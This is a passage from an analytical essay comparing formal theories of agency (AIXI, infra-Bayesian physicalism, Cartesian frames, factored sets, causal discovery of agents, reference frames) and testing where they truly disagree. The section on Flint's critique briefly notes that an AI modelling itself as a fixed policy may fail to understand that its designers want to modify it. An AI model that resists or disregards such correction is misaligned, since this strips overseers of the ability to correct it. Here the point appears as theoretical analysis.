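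*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explicitly leaves the boundary between agent and environment to an observer, who also chooses which combined states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good states that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that agent state within the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently.

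Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, even a doorstop. A doorstop's model is trivial because it has only one state and its belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues suggest trying to remove the observer by studying every possible division into agent and environment and every possible goal, but leave this for future work.

*Discovering agents* derives more of the agent's external form, because its experiments identify which variables are decisions. DeepMind (2022) presented the method as a way to check whether a diagram of an AI training setup is accurate. But someone must still choose the variables, as they must choose the partition that represents the agent in Garrabrant's factored sets and the possible actions and observations in Kosoy and Appel's physicalism. Each of these three theories derives part of the agent's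 boundary or channels, but none derives all of both.

A review posted under *Selection Theorems* responds to this objection by arguing that a weak assumption can still support a strong conclusion. Its example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 orders. Every such method therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, regardless of the program or computer. Richens and colleagues' theorem is similarly general, since it assumes competence and a simple environment but nothing about how the agent works inside.

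However, the sorting result depends on the assumed interface. The limit doesn't apply to a method that sorts numbers by reading their digits instead of comparing them with one another. How much such an assumption limits a theorem depends on the system. A chess program has a fixed list of moves, so deriving that list would add little. But Emmy, the embedded agent, can also affect the world through the heat her thinking gives off or through someone who reads her source code, so a theorem that lists her actions in advance may leave out the most important ones.

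## Do the programs disagree about what an agent is?

The theories described so far differ in which parts of an agent they take as given, which they derive and which they leave out. For example, a theory that lists an agent's actions in advance takes those actions as given.

| Theory | Boundary | Actions | Goals | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and environments | Given | Given | Given, as a reward or utility | Given | Given |
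| Joint histories | Given | Given | Given, as a reward | Given, for actions as well as percepts | Given |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Given | Given | Given, as a reward | Given, as sets of distributions | Given |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Derived from where the agent's program runs | Given | Given, as a loss | Given, as sets of distributions | Given within the agent's own history |
| Natural latents | None | None | None | Given | None |
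| Causal variables with experiments | Derived, once someone picks the variables | Derived | Derived | Given | Derived, as causal order |
| Factored sets | The modeller picks a partition as the agent | The parts of that partition | The modeller picks what the agent cares about, without ranking it | Optional | Derived |
| Cartesian frames | The modeller picks one for each frame | Given, as options that may be whole plans | None | None | The modeller adds an order |

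A theory can specify the boundary between agent and environment without specifying which side is the agent. The definitions of agent and environment in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) are symmetric, like Hutter's two computers, so telling them apart requires something else, such as a reward.

### Four pictures of an agent

These theories appear to describe different kinds of thing. Hutter's agent is a policy outside the world. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent is a computation that the world runs. For Wentworth and Lorell, an agent is something that holds a model. In a Cartesian frame, the agent is one side of a division that the modeller chose. These differences become clear when something happens to the agent.

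Suppose someone smashes the computer that an AI system runs on. In Hutter's theory, this can at worst stop the percepts. It can't change the policy, which still has an action for every action-observation history. In physicalism, the agent continues to exist only if some other part of the world runs the same program. In a Cartesian frame, the smashing is a column in which every option leads to the same world, like the meteor that strikes before the person is born. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, there is nothing to destroy, because a model can fit the world whether or not anyone is using it.

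Suppose someone copies the system onto a second computer. For a physicalist agent, the world then runs one program in two places, and the program's output determines what happens in both. In Hutter's theory, the second computer is part of the environment. A Cartesian frame is a table that pairs every option for the agent (a row) with every option for the environment (a column). It can't put an exact copy's choices among the environment's options, because the table would then need a cell in which the agent cooperates and its copy defects. The copy's behaviour has to go into the cells instead, so that each row determines both moves.

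The theories also differ on whether an agent can have parts that are agents. Garrabrant's frames have subagents, while Hutter's theory has no way to represent one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study the question with causal models in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. The system as a whole seems to pursue the reward, although neither part does.

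Jørgensen and colleagues explain this by showing that a simple model with one reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the model with two agents, which roughly means that it preserves the detailed model's causal relations. They use the same method to measure how far different voting rules turn a group of voters into a single agent. Some groups qualify under one standard of rationality but not another.

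On concepts, Wentworth and Lorell disagree with Garrabrant only about whether a theory may start with the data already divided into variables. Wentworth and Lorell expect the environment to determine many of the concepts that different minds share. Garrabrant denies that variables have any reality beyond their information, but he doesn't conclude that one set of concepts is as good as another. He told Filan that the difference between blue and the invented colour grue is something "you can kind of get from raw data". Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is compatible with his view of variables, since it shows only that two natural latents contain the same information.

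### Different questions about the same agents

On another view, the programs are compatible because they address different questions, which can all be asked about the same agent, such as a person with an umbrella. Hutter and Kosoy ask what an agent can learn and how much reward it can expect. Wentworth and Lorell ask which concepts translate. Garrabrant's factored sets are about what comes before what, and his frames are about what an agent could do.

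Appel suggests staying agnostic about which type of infra-Bayesian hypothesis is right and working out when we can translate faithfully between types. But all four of Appel's types are hypotheses that an agent with fixed sets of actions and observations might hold, so being agnostic about them doesn't mean being agnostic about agents. Appel also connects two of the programs by noting that we can think of a deterministic environment as the opponent in a two-player game, much as Garrabrant can swap the agent and environment in a frame.

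Some researchers have worked with more than one formal object. Hutter devised AIXI, which keeps the policy and the environment separate, and later co-wrote papers on joint distributions that cover both. This suggests that he doesn't treat the separation as a fact about agents.

It is harder to tell whether Garrabrant thinks his two formalisms, frames and factored sets, agree. He told Filan that he hoped to carry much of the theory of frames over to factored sets, which makes the two sound like versions of one theory. But he moved on from frames because they left him dissatisfied. He described his method as taking an important notion apart when "the pieces don't fit together correctly", then going one step deeper. He also said that he keeps using models he knows to be wrong for as long as they produce good ideas, so he could use both formalisms without believing that they agree.

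The researchers' remarks about one another show both agreement and disagreement. *Discovering agents* describes its definition as fully consistent with decision theory and as a close match for Garrabrant's idea that agents let the future affect the past. In its diagrams, arrows run from the mechanisms behind an action's effects back to the agent's decision rule, against the direction of time. The same paper rejects a definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if a goal helps to compress a description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent.

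Garrabrant also reported a disagreement with Abram Demski, his co-author on *Embedded Agency*. Demski was building on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Garrabrant objected that logical induction relies on time, and "I don't know what time is yet". They disagreed about what a theory can safely take as given, which doesn't require them to disagree about which systems are agents.

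### Flint's criticism of the agent model

Alex Flint, then an independent researcher, criticised overuse of a model that most of these programs share. In what Flint calls the agent model, an agent receives observations from an environment and sends back actions, and the two are fundamentally separate. In the short essay *beware over use of the agent model*, Flint considers this a good way to look at a real phenomenon, the unusual influence that some parts of the world, such as people, have on the future. But Flint warns that if it is our only model, we can't tell which features belong to the world and which belong to the model. Engineers would make a similar mistake if they modelled refrigerators as ideal heat pumps so successfully that they forgot there was a difference.

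A day later, Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, described twelve errors that can follow from assuming that an agent's policy never changes. An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour and assumes those values are fixed will misunderstand children. An AI that models itself as having a fixed policy may overlook that its actions can alter its hardware, and may be unable to understand that its designers want to modify it.

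The first example is weaker than the second as a criticism of Hutter's theory. His policies take the whole action-observation history as input, so a single fixed policy can describe a child whose behaviour changes completely with experience. But it can't describe a change that doesn't arrive as a percept, such as a blow to the head or a new processor. Flint considers letting some actions modify the policy, but objects that if every part of it can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold.

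Flint had not yet read Garrabrant's posts on Cartesian frames. A commenter on the first essay suggested combining them with Flint's earlier account of optimisation, in which an optimising system moves predictably towards a small set of target states. The commenter weakened Garrabrant's condition for ensuring a fact, so that some row has to lead to a target world in a large share of the columns rather than all of them, and added the condition that the agent chooses this row. In the umbrella table with the meteor, the plan "carry only in rain" makes the umbrella match the weather in two of the three columns. A person who follows this plan could count as optimising for a match, although they can't ensure one.

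This would let frames distinguish having options from pursuing a goal, which they can't do now. It would also help Flint's account, which *Discovering agents* criticises for not specifying which part of an optimising system is the agent. But someone would have to decide how large a share is enough, and whether a rare event like a meteor strike should count as much as an ordinary one like a sunny day.

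### Is agency relative to a reference frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. They adapt a definition from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) and split it into four properties: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. For each property, they argue that we can't tell whether a system has it until we make some further choice.

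We can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different places. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The choice can affect how well an agent seems to perform. For example, a person who sometimes misreads the sky follows the best possible policy if their eyes belong to the environment, but falls short of it if their eyes belong to the agent.

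A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. To make the idea of a source of action precise, Abel and colleagues use the method of *Discovering agents*. They claim that in some cases one reasonable choice of causal variables reveals an agent and another doesn't, for example when a model of a person with an umbrella leaves out whether the person gets wet.

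Any system with outputs behaves consistently with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to describe a system by its goals.

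Whether a person adapts depends on which changes we count. Someone who plans to carry an umbrella only in the rain acts differently in different weather, which looks adaptive, but they follow one fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same weather.

A reference frame is a set of four such choices, and it differs from a Cartesian frame. A Cartesian frame fixes a boundary and lists what each side could do, but it has no standard for goals or adaptation. It can therefore never show that something isn't an agent, which is why Shah could apply it to the atmosphere. A reference frame is supposed to determine whether something is an agent, but it doesn't list options or the worlds they lead to. Garrabrant also gives exact rules for comparing Cartesian frames on the same set of worlds, and reference frames still lack such rules.

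One weakness of the argument is that its conclusion covers every measurement, while its claims about the four properties cover only "nearly all" systems, "many" systems or some cases. A defender could answer that a measurement can require a frame even when all reasonable frames give the same result. That would save the conclusion but make it less interesting, because all reasonable frames might then agree on whether a rock is an agent.

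A deeper objection is that Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition the argument borrows, don't let an observer draw the boundary. A table, pen, computer and lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent were a unit only in this sense, it would depend on an observer, who is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on forever. They therefore require an agent to define its own boundary, as a living cell does by continually producing the parts that keep it separate from its surroundings. Under this requirement, a thermostat isn't an agent, no matter where we draw its boundary.

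This standard is strict enough that AIXI would fail too, since none of the theories in the table requires an agent to maintain itself. The standard also answers a somewhat different question. The regress shows that an observer can't explain why there are agents, but observers might still need a frame to measure them. Recent work in the same tradition relies partly on such a frame. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines autonomy as a system's regeneration of the constraints that hold it together, each of which acts, decays and recovers on its own timescale. It describes the resulting research program as "scale-explicit", so a researcher still has to specify the scale.

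Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, accept that existing definitions depend on the observer and consider this a flaw. They argue that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that makes it act. They class *Discovering agents* and the work of Virgo and colleagues as approaches that model agents from outside. In their proposal, an agent follows its own laws at a coarser level than its physical parts, and changes at that level can start an action. They aim to explain how an action begins, but they assume the distinction between the system and its environment.

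A more practical reply is that some frames are better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable is an agent relative to a constant utility function, for the same reason that a zero reward fits all behaviour. Describing a rock this way leads to no false predictions, but it doesn't help predict anything. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances, and they prove that non-trivial agency can't first appear at a higher level of abstraction.

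Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames. If it were, calling the choice arbitrary, as they do, would be too strong, but researchers would still have to choose a frame. MacDermott and colleagues, whose goal-directedness score is based on prediction, warn that the score depends heavily on which variables we measure. For example, any policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. They recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

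### A test for real disagreement

We can call a difference between two formalisms substantive if they imply different conclusions about the same situation and no translation removes the difference. A difference isn't substantive if one formalism implies no conclusion. For example, Garrabrant's theory implies that rain comes before umbrella, while a causal graph of the two can't show which comes first, so the theory and the graph don't contradict each other.

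Several apparent disagreements fail this test. MacDermott and colleagues draw the same mouse-and-cheese example twice, with and without separate variables for the mechanisms. The algorithm from *Discovering agents* finds an agent only in the drawing with mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues' own score is the same for both, so the disagreement was about the drawing. The actor-critic system can be both two agents and one, because a valid abstraction connects the two descriptions.

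The person who misreads the sky is a similar case. In Hutter's theory they receive an observation, while in Garrabrant's frame they don't observe whether it rains. If we turn Hutter's policies and environments into a frame whose worlds record how the sky looks, the person observes how it looks but still doesn't observe whether it rains. Hutter would agree with both statements, so the theories differ only in how they use the word "observe".

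The two programs still differ about death. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences, knows its environment, can end its life, and will get only negative rewards if it doesn't. If we interpret missing probability as death, an agent of Hutter's kind ends its life. In the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, such an agent can't rank death above any life, so it stays alive. The first agent's preference therefore can't be translated into that version. But Ogren's version of physicalism allows the preference and starts from the same kind of hypothesis, so the disagreement comes from the bridge transform and not from the starting object.

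Agents also act differently in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but the starting object doesn't determine their choice here either. Agents with the same beliefs about universes can cooperate or defect, depending on whether they update on their own actions. If we translate the cooperating agent's beliefs as a whole into a single environment, an agent that plans with that environment also cooperates, but it does so because it believes that its own move causes its twin's move.

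The starting object does matter for a person who wants their old garden watered after moving away. Suppose they can hire one of two gardeners and will never find out whether the garden was watered. The first would water it with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. An agent whose goals cover only action-observation histories can't care about the garden itself, as a physicalist agent can, but we can imitate that goal by giving a value of 0.9 to every history in which the person hires the first gardener and 0.2 to every history in which they hire the second. Both agents then hire the first gardener.

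The two agents still disagree about how things turned out. If the gardener never comes, the physicalist agent has failed, but the other agent's history is worth 0.9, the same as if the garden had been watered. As with the twins, translating into histories preserves the choice but not the reason for it. No such translation can remove the disagreement about the outcome, because the history is the same whether or not the garden is watered.
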